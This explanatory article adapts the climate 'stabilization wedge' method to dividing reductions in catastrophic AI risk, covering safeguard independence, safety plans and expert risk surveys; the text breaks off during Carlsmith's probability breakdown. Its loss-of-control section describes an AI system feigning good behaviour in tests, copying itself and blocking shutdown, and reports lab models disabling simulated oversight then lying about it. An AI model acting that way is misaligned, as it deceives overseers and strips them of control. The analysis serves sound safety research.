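# Dividing the reduction of catastrophic AI risk among separate safety measures

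## What it means to divide a reduction in risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the probability, over a stated period, that artificial intelligence causes harm on the scale of mass death or a permanent loss of human control. Companies, governments and researchers have proposed many steps to lower it, from filters on chatbots to international treaties, and hardly anyone claims that a single step would be enough. Dividing the reduction among several steps is a way to check whether they would be enough together. An analyst starts with how far the risk has to fall, say from 10% to 1% over ten years, assigns part of that fall to each step, and then asks whether each step can deliver its part. The idea comes from climate policy, where Stephen Pacala and Robert Socolow split a required cut in carbon emissions into equal "wedges" in 2004. A probability differs from a tonnage of carbon, however, so some terms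 need to be defined first.

### Catastrophe and the two pathways to it

The definition above is narrow. It leaves out fraud, job losses and the erosion of people's ability to decide for themselves, all of which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) covers at length. It is also a little vague, since "mass death" doesn't specify a number. An analyst who takes it to mean at least a thousand deaths will estimate a higher probability than one who takes it to mean at least a hundred million, and their estimates won't be comparable. The threshold has to stay the same for the starting risk, the target and every step in between.

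A pathway is one route to catastrophe, and the two that matter most here are misuse and loss of control. Misuse means that people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm. In the usual example, a small group with little laboratory training makes a biological weapon, using an AI model's help to obtain and grow a dangerous virus, and then releases it. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology procedures, and that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Experts disagree about how much this raises the actual danger. Early studies that compared people with and without AI help found little or no effect, but a later one found that AI helped substantially on stand-in tasks. Some experts still expect most novices to fail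 at the physical work, which involves equipment, regulated materials and difficult procedures.

Loss of control means that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. For example, a company might let an AI system run much of its research on a large cloud account. The system could pursue a goal its developers did not intend, behave well in tests, copy itself to servers elsewhere and block attempts to shut it down. Bengio and colleagues write that the system would need the ability to undermine control, a propensity to use that ability, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Parts of this scenario have occurred in laboratory experiments, where models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Experts disagree widely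 about the scenario as a whole. Some find it implausible, and others consider human extinction a possible outcome.

Keeping the pathways apart matters because few safety measures work on both. Screening orders for synthetic DNA makes the virus harder to obtain but does almost nothing to stop an AI system from copying itself between data centres. Tighter security at AI companies is a partial exception. In *What would actually reduce AI risk*, Benjamin Todd points out that weak security makes it easier for outsiders to steal a model and for AI agents to escape.

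### Periods, conditions and independence

A probability of catastrophe means little without the period it covers. If the risk is 1% a year, the chance of getting through ten years safely is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, so the risk over the decade is 9.6%. Adding up the yearly risks gives 10%, which is close enough. But if the risk is 10% a year, adding gives 100%, when the actual risk over the decade is 65%.

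The conversion assumes that the yearly risk is constant, but for AI it may well not be. Much of the danger could fall in the few years when systems first become able to do serious damage. A ten-year risk of 10% might mean about 1% every year, or nearly all of the danger might fall in year four. A safeguard that takes effect in year six could reduce the ten-year risk substantially in the first case but hardly at all in the second.

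A conditional probability is the chance of one event given that another has happened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that some group seriously attempts an AI-assisted biological attack within ten years, and a 5% chance that such an attempt kills on a catastrophic scale. The risk of catastrophe from this route is then 5% of 20%, or 1%, so quoting the 5% as the risk would overstate it fivefold. Halving either probability halves the risk, so one can directly compare deterrence, which makes attempts less likely, with better vaccines, which make an attempt less likely to be catastrophic.

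Two safeguards are independent if the failure of one does not change the chance that the other fails. Suppose two filters each miss one dangerous request in ten. If they are independent, one in a hundred gets past both. But if the second filter misses half of the requests that the first one missed, perhaps because both fail on the same unusual phrasing, five in a hundred get through. Each filter may still miss only one in ten overall, so testing them separately would not reveal the problem.

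The same uncertainty arises when adding up risks instead of safeguards. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed a panel of 272 experts, who gave each of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 5% probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, even assuming people take pragmatic steps against it. The risks include environmental harm and unemployment, not only mass death and loss of control. If each probability were exactly 5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 71% with independent outcomes and 5% with outcomes that all happened together or not at all. The survey gives no joint estimate but notes that the outcomes are likely correlated, so the true chance could be far below 71%.

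### What a safety measure does to a risk

A measure here is any technical, organisational or legal step that lowers the risk. Its effect is the share of the risk that it removes where people apply it, and its coverage is the share of the risk to which they apply it at a given time. Suppose that the baseline risk, which is the risk if nobody adds anything to what is already certain to happen, is 10%. A measure with an effect of 50% and a coverage of 60% removes 30% of the baseline risk and leaves 7%. Raising its effect to 100% would still leave 4%, because the measure does not cover 40% of the baseline risk. Residual risk is the risk left after all the measures have been applied.

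Coverage is a share of the risk, so counting companies can mislead. If nine in ten AI developers adopt a safeguard and the tenth is the reckless one, coverage may be closer to half than to 90%. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are hard to cover. Bengio and colleagues note that developers cannot recall them after release, that users can remove their safeguards more easily, and that people can run them where nobody is monitoring. As a result, someone blocked by one company's filter may switch to a model without one, in which case the filter has removed less risk than its test results suggest.

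Many authors define risk as probability combined with severity, as Risto Uuk and colleagues do in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024). Catastrophic risk in the sense above is only the probability that harm crosses a threshold. A stockpile of masks that cut a pandemic's deaths from a hundred million to ten million would greatly reduce risk under the first definition, but it might not reduce risk at all under the second if both death tolls lie above the threshold. This drawback comes with having a single number to divide.

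To divide a reduction in risk among measures, an analyst needs to find out how much each measure contributes, whether the measures fail separately, and whether each can be in place in time, given its lead time. A measure's lead time is the interval between the decision to use it and when it reaches the coverage the analyst has assumed.

In a toy case, four measures that each halve the risk and fail independently would bring it from 10% down to about 0.6%, a sixteenfold reduction. If two of them fail in exactly the same cases, together they only halve the risk, which leaves it at 1.25%. If a third also arrives only after the dangerous years, the risk is 2.5%. If the fourth also removes only a fifth of the risk, where the analyst had hoped for half, the risk is 4%, and the four measures together have reduced it by a factor of 2.5 instead of 16.

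### Safety plans as lists of partial measures

Published plans for AI safety mostly suit this sort of accounting already, because they combine separate measures. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* suggests that AI safety may have to rely, as climate policy has, on a patchwork of politically expedient measures. The better-known plans also combine different measures, though in a more orderly way.

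Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues for working this way in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*. Misaligned AI here means systems whose goals conflict with what people intend. Karnofsky prefers "playbook" to "plan" because "plan" suggests that failure is nearly certain unless several particular things go right. He thinks humanity has a nontrivial chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety barely grows. So he looks for interventions that help a little even with partial success, help more as they succeed more, and are worth having even if people badly neglect the others.

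He names four, and for each he describes what a small and a large success would do:

- Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what people intend. Modest progress might make the feedback in training accurate enough for the first systems of roughly human ability to turn out safe. The large success would be a technique that is cheap and keeps working far beyond human ability.
- Standards and monitoring could begin with an imperfect voluntary rule, for instance that no company deploys a model able to replicate on its own without strong assurances of security and alignment. They could end with governments enforcing such rules across borders.
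- A successful but careful AI company could pay for safety research and establish practices that its rivals copy. With a lead of several months it could put its own early systems to work on huge amounts of safety research.
- Information security could make it difficult and unreliable even for a state to steal a finished model. Karnofsky sees little prospect here of a success so large that it would suffice without the rest.

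Karnofsky considers the careful company the trickiest of the four interventions, with the greatest potential for harm, and discloses that his wife is the president of Anthropic. The four interventions also overlap. He expects that one really convincing demonstration of a deceptive model, which is a product of alignment research, would do a lot to strengthen the case for standards. A standards regime could also improve security by including retaliation against attempts to steal models. An analyst who credits each intervention in full could therefore count the same reduction in risk twice.

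The *International AI Safety Report* calls the general idea defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection so that one can fail without disaster. Bengio and colleagues compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where a hole in one slice lies over solid cheese in the next. They also give the example of infectious disease, against which vaccines, masks and hand-washing all fail some of the time but together cut infections substantially. Their layers are technical, organisational and societal, and some are far removed from the AI model, such as controls on the reagents needed for a biological attack. They expect the approach to help mainly against accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, which include both pathways to catastrophe, and less against systemic harms such as disruption of the labour market. The report defines the layers as independent, but one has to check whether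 a real set of layers is independent.

*Putting up Bumpers*, an essay by Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman, applies similar thinking to a single AI system with roughly the abilities of a human expert. The bumpers are checks for misalignment, such as audits of the model's internal workings, deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and monitoring after release. When a check finds a warning sign, the developers look for the cause, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again. Bowman thinks no single check is robust enough to rely on, but he expects half a dozen, which he calls largely independent, to be enough for systems of this kind. He grants that repeatedly retraining against the same checks can select for a model that evades them.

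These authors seldom give a size or a date. Karnofsky attaches neither to any of his four interventions. Bengio and colleagues put no failure rate on any layer in their account of defence in depth, and Bowman puts no detection rate on any bumper. Bowman does give a reason for caution about numbers, which is that the damage done by repeated retraining depends partly on how likely misalignment was to begin with, and people disagree about that likelihood. Todd lists eleven priorities, from alignment research to monitoring wastewater for new viruses, and believes that together they could greatly improve humanity's chances, but he doesn't say how much any of them would add. CFG's *AI preparedness* goes further, rating twenty policy options for Europe on urgency, political tractability and difficulty of implementation. These ratings help to decide what to do first, but nobody can multiply them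 together to get a residual risk.

Other projects mainly classify the measures. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* gathers proposals from many documents into one draft taxonomy, partly because each document uses its own jargon. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* describes a deeper problem, the lack of any framework for comparing interventions at different points, such as the training data and the finished application.

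Some people doubt that partial measures are worth adding up. *Bridge Thinking and Wall Thinking*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contrasts people who see safety work as a wall, where every brick helps, with people who see it as a bridge, where half of one is useless. Its example of bridge thinking is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which openly asks for an international treaty and regards anything less as insufficient. A bridge-like measure can still enter the calculation, with no effect up to some threshold and a large effect beyond it, but an analyst cannot credit half a bridge with half its effect. A hypothetical example in the discussion under the post is that small improvements in the tools for reading a model's internal workings might yield almost nothing, while really good tools would make a lot of further progress easy. The arithmetic may also support the bridge view.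 If the measures on a list, honestly estimated, cut the risk fourfold and the target is a hundredfold cut, the list is inadequate however sensible each measure may be.

A few works give numbers or dates. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under his most ambitious plan and 75% under a fifth, Plan E, in which hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. These plans differ in many respects at once, so the estimates don't show how much any single measure reduces the risk. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a course of events in which action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. Ten extra years would help every measure with a long lead time, though how much depends on what people do with them.

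*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) may be the closest existing work to a wedge analysis. It models the routes to disaster and links them to a set of interventions, including boards to review risky research, support for safety work, and restrictions built into an AI's hardware or software. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a full wedge analysis of AI risk, which would set the required reduction (the baseline risk divided by the target), divide it among measures, and check the size, independence and lead time of each. Anyone who wants such an analysis has to assemble it from parts developed for other purposes.

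## The climate wedge method

Such an analysis is modeled on the climate wedges that Pacala, an ecologist, and Socolow, an engineer, both at Princeton University, introduced in *Stabilization Wedges*, a short article published in *Science* in August 2004. They claimed that the world could hold its emissions level for fifty years by expanding technologies it already had. Socolow (2011) recalled in *Wedges Reaffirmed* that this surprised many people, because the US government was then saying that the necessary tools did not exist. At one conference, he heard the energy secretary, Spencer Abraham, insist that the world needed a discovery akin to that of electricity.

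### From a doubling of emissions to seven wedges

Pacala and Socolow wanted to keep the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air near 500 parts per million, less than double the preindustrial level of 280. The concentration was about 375 in 2004. Very roughly, this goal requires emissions to stay at the 2004 level of 7 billion tonnes of carbon a year for fifty years and then fall. (A tonne of carbon corresponds to 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the unit used in most later work.) They expected that without any climate policy, emissions would keep growing by 1.5% a year, as they had for thirty years, and reach about 14 billion tonnes a year by 2054.

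They simplified both paths to straight lines. The gap between the lines is a triangle that grows from zero in 2004 to 7 billion tonnes a year in 2054, so its area is ½ × 50 × 7, or 175 billion tonnes. That is a third of what the world would otherwise emit over the period. They then divided the triangle into seven wedges. Each wedge grows steadily from zero to 1 billion tonnes a year of avoided emissions in 2054, for a total of 25 billion tonnes over the fifty years.

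The definition specifies a wedge's size and growth rate, but not which strategy must supply it. More efficient cars can supply one, and so can ending deforestation. Socolow (2004), in *Stabilization Wedges*, a summary for a United Nations climate workshop, recommended the wedge because it makes all strategies comparable and lets people discuss cost, pace, risk and trade-offs in numbers. Fifty years suited this purpose because it is about the length of a career or the lifetime of a power plant.

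The 2004 article lists fifteen options that were already in use on an industrial scale. Pacala and Socolow thought each could supply at least one wedge, but doubted that any could do even half the job alone. Four options save energy, nine change how the world produces electricity and fuel, and two store carbon in forests and farmland. Only seven wedges are needed, so no single option is indispensable, and someone who opposes nuclear power can try to fill the triangle without it.

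### How much of each technology a wedge requires

To check whether an option was realistic, Pacala and Socolow compared how much of it the world would need in 2054 with how much existed in 2004. For electricity, they calculated how much coal power each option would have to replace. Efficient coal plants with a combined capacity of 700 gigawatts, running at 90% of capacity, emit 1 billion tonnes of carbon a year. A source that emits no carbon therefore provides one wedge if it replaces 700 gigawatts of such plants by 2054. Gas plants emit about half as much carbon, so they would have to replace 1,400 gigawatts.

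A wedge from nuclear power requires 700 gigawatts of additional reactors, about twice the capacity that existed in 2004. Spread over fifty years, this is 14 gigawatts a year, roughly the pace at which the world built reactors between 1975 and 1990. Because the industry had already built at that pace, the obstacles Pacala and Socolow raised were mostly political. The public would have to regain confidence in reactor safety and waste disposal, and governments would have to agree on controls over uranium enrichment and plutonium.

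Wind turbines often stand idle, so Pacala and Socolow counted 3 gigawatts of turbines as equal to 1 gigawatt of coal. One wedge takes about 2,000 gigawatts of wind power, or two million turbines of a megawatt each. The world had 40 gigawatts at the time, so wind capacity would have to grow to 50 times its size. A wedge of solar power also takes about 2,000 gigawatts, but only 3 existed, so solar capacity would have to grow to about 700 times its size. Over fifty years, that means average growth of only 8% a year for wind and 14% for solar, and both were then growing by some 30% a year. However, a technology that grows quickly while it is small may not keep doing so.

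The same check revealed other limits. A wedge of ethanol would need 250 million hectares of plantations, about a sixth of the world's cropland, and would compete with food. A wedge of carbon storage would need 3,500 projects the size of Sleipner, a Norwegian scheme that injects carbon dioxide under the North Sea. These comparisons give readers something more definite to debate than whether an option is "promising", though they don't establish that anyone will build the plantations or storage projects.

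### The baseline and double counting

The number seven depends heavily on the baseline, which in this case is the path of emissions without climate policy. Pacala and Socolow reported that if emissions grew by 2% a year instead of 1.5%, the world would need about ten wedges, and at 3% about eighteen. The calculation is easy to reproduce. If emissions start at 7 billion tonnes and grow at a yearly rate *g*, the total over fifty years is

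7 × ((1 + *g*)⁵⁰ − 1) / ln(1 + *g*).

Emissions would total about 520 billion tonnes at 1.5% growth, 598 at 2% and 801 at 3%, compared with 350 if they stayed level. Subtracting 350 from each figure and dividing by the 25 billion tonnes in a wedge gives 6.8, 9.9 and 18.1 wedges. Doubling the growth rate from 1.5% to 3% therefore multiplies the number of wedges needed by more than two and a half.

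Pacala and Socolow chose these three rates because, over the previous thirty years, the world economy had grown by 3% a year, energy use by 2% and carbon emissions by 1.5%. A baseline of 1.5% assumes that people will keep using energy more efficiently, which avoids the need for eight wedges, and keep shifting to cleaner fuels, which avoids another three. If those trends stopped, the number of wedges needed would rise from seven to eighteen, even if none of the original seven were abandoned.

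A wind farm therefore earns no credit if a company would have built it anyway. Pacala and Socolow expected most readers to reject at least one of the fifteen options for this reason, and to disagree about which one.

They also warned that the same emissions "cannot be displaced twice". For example, cleaner electricity leaves less carbon for efficient appliances to save. Two of their options for cars show how large this overlap can be. If two billion cars are on the road in 2054, raising their fuel economy from 30 to 60 miles per gallon saves one wedge, or 1 billion tonnes of carbon a year, and so does halving the distance each car travels. Either step halves the cars' emissions, so the baseline must be 2 billion tonnes a year. Taking both steps leaves a quarter of that, or 0.5 billion tonnes, so together they save 1.5 wedges instead of 2.

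The options overlap even more in coal power. Six of the fifteen act on it at least in part: more efficient coal plants, gas in place of coal, carbon capture, nuclear, wind and solar. For the first of these, Pacala and Socolow assume that coal power doubles by 2054 and runs at 40% efficiency. By their figures, it would then emit about 2.7 billion tonnes a year, which is too little to supply six wedges. They deal with such interactions in a supplement to the article, but anyone who just picks seven options from the list may miss them.

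### Later counts, from nine wedges to thirty-seven

Socolow reported in 2011 that emissions had risen by more than a quarter between 2001 and 2008. That is over 3% a year, twice the rate he and Pacala had assumed in their baseline. He now estimated that nine wedges were needed, and that starting seven years late would add 50 parts per million to the eventual concentration and nearly half a degree Celsius to the warming. Robert Fri, a former deputy head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, commented that the wedges had gained a new use as a measure of the harm caused by delay.

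In *The Zombie Climate Wedges*, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. (2011) called the analysis wrong from the start, because emissions had grown considerably faster than its baseline. This is a strong objection to the count of seven wedges but a weaker one to the method, since Pacala and Socolow had also published counts for faster growth and had expected governments to revise the size of the triangle periodically.

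Changing the goal affects the number of wedges more than the faster growth in emissions does. Holding emissions level was only ever a first stage, because the concentration of carbon dioxide keeps rising until net emissions fall nearly to zero. Phasing out emissions completely within fifty years, starting from 2010, takes 31 wedges under a high-emissions scenario. Nine hold emissions level, ten more bring them down to zero, and twelve are "hidden" wedges, the improvements already assumed in the baseline. In simulations with one British climate model, the concentration passed 500 parts per million by 2049 even with emissions held at their 2010 level. That model responds more strongly to emissions than its peers, so the date may be too early, but holding emissions level no longer looked like a solution.

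Nathan Johnson, a doctoral student at Imperial College London, measured the world's actual progress in wedges, a project outlined in UKRI's *Measuring the progress towards transforming the global energy system*. He published the result with Robert Gross and Iain Staffell in 2021. They found that the world had made net progress of about 1.5 of the original seven wedges, give or take 0.9. Some options, such as more efficient vehicles, had advanced considerably, while others, including the protection of tropical forests in Asia and Africa, had gone backwards.

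Johnson and Staffell (2026) rebuilt the method for the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C in *Democratizing climate change mitigation pathways using modernized stabilization wedges*. Their wedge grows over thirty years until it avoids 2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year in 2050. This unit converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. They found 36 strategies that could each supply at least one wedge, including some that the 2004 list left out, such as eating about 30% less meat or flying about 70% less. They calculated that the world needs around 20 wedges on top of the 17 that current policies should deliver.

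Johnson and Staffell had earlier counted 33 wedges for the same 1.5°C target in *Revisiting Climate Stabilisation Wedges* (2023). This hardly conflicts with the later paper's 20, because the two counts start from different baselines. The 33 wedges start from a world with no climate policy, where warming reaches 4°C by 2100. Current policies would supply 12 of them if governments delivered them in full, leaving 21. By 2026 Johnson and Staffell credited current policies with 17 wedges, which raised the total to about 37 but barely changed the number still needed. Their 2023 presentation also contains a count of exactly 20, but for 2°C and from the no-policy baseline.

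| Count | What one wedge avoids in its final year | Goal | Baseline | Wedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacala and Socolow, 2004 | 1 billion tonnes of carbon | Level emissions for 50 years | Growth of 1.5% a year | 7 |
| Socolow, 2011 | 1 billion tonnes of carbon | Level emissions for 50 years | Updated for growth since 2004 | 9 |
| Phase-out from 2010 | 1 billion tonnes of carbon | Zero emissions within 50 years | Past improvements continue | 19 (31 if they stop) |
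| Johnson and Staffell, 2023 | 2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide | 1.5°C | No climate policy | 33 |
| Johnson and Staffell, 2026 | 2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent | 1.5°C | Current policies | About 20 |

The figure in the last column roughly triples between 2004 and 2026 because the newer wedge is much smaller. It avoids about 30 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in total, compared with about 90 billion for the old one. Twenty new wedges come to 600 billion tonnes, slightly less than the 640 billion or so in the original triangle. The time available has changed more, from fifty years to thirty, and several of those thirty have already passed.

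Johnson and Staffell also calculated that the strategies can be combined in about 6.9 trillion ways to supply 20 wedges. The number is so large partly because many strategies can supply more than one wedge. There is therefore no single correct plan, but any plan would be hard to carry out because each wedge is an enormous undertaking.

### The dispute over cost and new technology

In 2002 Martin Hoffert and colleagues wrote in *Science* that people were overestimating how ready the available technologies were, and called for "revolutionary changes" such as fusion, solar power from space and artificial photosynthesis. Pacala and Socolow agreed that the world would need revolutionary technology after 2054 and that research on it had to begin immediately, but they thought that scaling up available technologies would be enough for the first fifty years.

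Critics felt this made the problem look too easy. Kloor (2011), in *Wedges*, quoted a book in which Pielke credited the 2004 article with spreading the view that cutting carbon is a political problem rather than a technological one. The political scientist David Victor, quoted in *Wedges reaffirmed(?)* (Curry 2011), thought the simplicity of claims like the wedges was part of the problem. Hoffert suggested in 2010 that the true number of wedges might be 18 to 25.

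The method also drew criticism over cost. Pacala and Socolow said little about it, except that a wedge would generally require some price on carbon. A classroom game based on their article shows the cost of each wedge only as one, two or three dollar signs. Richard Richels of the Electric Power Research Institute in the United States worried that players would think the whole task was easy.

Socolow wrote his 2011 essay partly to deny a journalist's report that he now considered the wedges a mistake. He wrote that one message of the 2004 article had been that the job ahead was daunting, and in talks he liked to describe the method as breaking a heroic challenge into "a limited set of monumental tasks". The record supports him, since he had told the Buenos Aires workshop in 2004 that no option was easy to scale up or free of environmental and social harms. He still believed that technologies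 already in use could keep emissions in 2061 no higher than in 2011.

Socolow conceded that advocates of prompt action, himself included, should have admitted more openly that every solution carries risk. Very large biofuel plantations can disrupt the food supply, and expanding nuclear power worldwide without effective controls on uranium and plutonium can make nuclear war more likely. He concluded that goals tougher than holding emissions level could lead people to adopt solutions that do more harm than climate change itself. David Hawkins of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, found this puzzling. He wrote that Socolow had offered no evidence for the link, and that the proper response to a harmful measure is to remove it from the portfolio or make it safer, not to weaken the goal.

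Part of the disagreement was about the goal. Existing technologies might be able to hold emissions level but not bring them to zero at a price anyone would pay, so each side could be right about its own target. Progress since then has been mixed. Grimwood reports in *Six trillion ways to save 1.5°C* that the world installed around 600 gigawatts of solar power in 2024. At that pace, it takes less than four years to add the 2,000 gigawatts that Pacala and Socolow wanted by 2054 for one wedge, which once meant a 700-fold expansion. Carbon capture, on which three of their fifteen options relied, would still have to expand more than a hundredfold to supply one of the new, smaller wedges. Emissions still reached a record high in 2024, according to KAIST's *36 Solutions to Stabilize Earth’s Climate*.

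### From tonnes to probabilities

Much of this carries over to AI risk. An analyst can express different safety measures in one unit, list more of them than the target requires, and ask how much each has to grow from its present size. As with wind farms, a safeguard that companies would adopt anyway doesn't count toward the target. The analyst also has to consider side effects, because a measure that reduces misuse could make loss of control more likely, much as a nuclear wedge can lower emissions but raise the danger of war.

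In 2011 Christopher Field, an ecologist at the Carnegie Institution, pointed out that wedges start small, but that even the small end requires research, experience and a settled policy. Building a wedge later and much faster is a lot harder. That same year, Socolow recommended setting targets for ten and twenty years ahead as well as fifty, and revising them as often as every decade. For AI, a decade between revisions would probably be far too long.

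Catastrophic risk, however, needs a different unit. Tonnes of avoided emissions can be added together as long as none are counted twice, but percentage points of risk cannot. A measure that halves a risk of 10% removes five points. A second measure that halves the remaining risk removes only two and a half, although it is just as effective. The two steps for cars behaved in the same way, because both acted on the same emissions. Climate policy has to correct for this in sectors where many measures overlap. With catastrophic risk it is the usual case, since most measures act on a risk that others have already reduced. A better unit is therefore the halving, which cuts the remaining risk in half. Going from 10% to 1% takes about 3.32 halvings, because 2 to the power of 3.32 is about 10.

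Partial success also means something different for AI risk than for carbon emissions. Carbon accumulates, so a wind programme that collapses in its fortieth year has still avoided thirty-nine years of emissions, and its collapse doesn't undo the emissions that reactors have avoided. A safeguard against AI misuse might work for nine years and fail in the tenth, which could be the year somebody makes a serious attempt. It may also fail against the same attempt that gets past the other safeguards.

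Even in climate policy, some readers want to know how likely a plan is to fail. When the abstract of Johnson and Staffell's paper reached a mailing list on carbon removal, a member named Brian Cady objected that they promised to limit warming to 1.5°C without mentioning any probability of failure. Emissions can at least be measured, which is how Johnson and his colleagues could report progress of 1.5 wedges out of seven. Nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe this way. If the risk is 1% a year, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 90%, and safety measures that cut the risk to a tenth would raise that chance to about 99%. Ten years without a catastrophe would be likely either way, so they would be very weak evidence of whether the measures had worked.

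## How large a reduction is required

The required reduction is the baseline risk divided by the target risk. If the baseline is 10% over some period and the target is 0.1% over the same period, the risk has to fall by a factor of 100. The baseline has to be estimated, because nobody can measure the risk of an AI catastrophe directly. These estimates differ by several orders of magnitude, and there is no agreed target.

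### Halvings and nines

The number of halvings is the logarithm of the reduction to base 2:

halvings = log₂(baseline ÷ target)

Reducing the risk from 10% to 0.1% takes 6.64 halvings, and reducing it from 1% to 0.1% takes 3.32. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) uses a similar unit from engineering, "nines of reliability". If *p* is the probability of success, the number of nines is −log₁₀(1 − *p*). A 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe is one nine and a 99.9% chance is three, so reducing the risk from 10% to 0.1% adds two nines, each equal to 3.32 halvings.

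The number of halvings required grows with the logarithm of the baseline risk, so modest disagreements about the baseline change it little. Doubling the baseline from 10% to 20% adds only one halving, whereas doubling the assumed growth of emissions raised the number of climate wedges from seven to eighteen. Disagreements about AI risk are usually large, however.

### What surveys and forecasting panels report

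The largest recent survey is the fourth by AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016. The group ran it in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, the group sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% responded, and 1,580 responses remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%.

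*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the 2023 wording, which asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The question has no end date, which is a serious gap for a wedge analysis. The respondents may have had this century in mind. Researchers' mean answer to a 2023 version limited to the next 100 years was 14.4%, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), not far below the 16.2% for the open-ended version.

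Between May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts and forecasters for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median expert estimate was 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, according to insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, gave medians of 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4% for the same years.

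The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also gives the panel's forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. If progress is slow, the experts' medians for the same three dates are 0.08%, 1% and 2%. If progress is rapid, so that AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030, the medians are 1%, 5% and 10%. The 2030 median is therefore more than twelve times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress.

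*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives much higher estimates for 2030, but it sets a much lower bar for catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. On average, its panel of 272 experts put the probability of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 at 21.5% if no new safeguards are introduced.

The last column below shows how many halvings each estimate would require if the target were 0.1% over the same period.

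| Group | Harm | Period | Estimate | Halvings to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts researchers, 2024 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None given | 10% (median) | 6.64 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | Over 10% of people die | By 2030 | 0.3% (median) | 1.58 |
| The same experts, if AI progress is rapid | Over 10% of people die | By 2030 | 1% (median) | 3.32 |
| The same experts, no scenario given | Over 10% of people die | By 2100 | 5% (median) | 5.64 |
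| Superforecasters, 2026 | Over 10% of people die | By 2100 | 2.4% (median) | 4.58 |
| Panel of 272 experts, 2025 | For example, a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | By 2030 | 21.5% (mean) | 7.75 |

### Why the estimates differ so much

The estimates vary partly because they define catastrophe differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* compares its results with forecasting tournaments that defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, or a tenth of humanity. The tournament estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. A cyberattack that causes $100 billion in losses is far more likely than deaths on that scale.

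The wording of a survey question can change the answers even when the event is the same or nearly the same. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when every occupation could be automated. Portfolio reports that the first group gave even odds by 2042 and the second by 2098. These sound like almost the same milestone, and the survey team could not fully explain the 56-year gap. *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, an opinion article in Scientific American, also objected to how the 2023 survey framed its extinction question. The survey's lead author replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misconceptions have led people to underrate the survey's methodology. Both could be right, since a carefully run survey can still get unstable answers about something nobody has observed.

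Estimates also depend on who is asked. When the organizers of a Harvard event put an adapted version of the extinction question to their audience, the mean answer was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk* attributes the difference largely to a self-selected audience, along with changes to the wording and two years of AI progress since the original survey. The AI Impacts sample, by contrast, probably underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, who now publish less in the venues it draws on. One such researcher, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, puts the risk of human extinction from AI within the next decade at over 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

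Consulting experts doesn't settle the matter either. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a median of 12% for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 and superforecasters gave 2.1%, according to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*. Both groups answered the same question, so definitions cannot explain the nearly sixfold gap. The experts know more about AI, but the forecasters have more practice estimating probabilities. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) also found in a survey that many AI experts know little about the arguments for the danger. Among well-known individuals, *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists estimates from below 0.01%, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. If the target is 0.1%, LeCun's estimate requires no reduction, while Yampolskiy's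 requires halving the risk nearly ten times.

It is easier to see where such gaps come from when someone writes out the steps. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did so in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He multiplied six probabilities for events before 2070, each conditional on the ones before it:

- 65% that people can feasibly and affordably build AI systems that plan, strategize and outperform humans in important domains
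- 80% that there are strong incentives to build them
- 40% that it is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy
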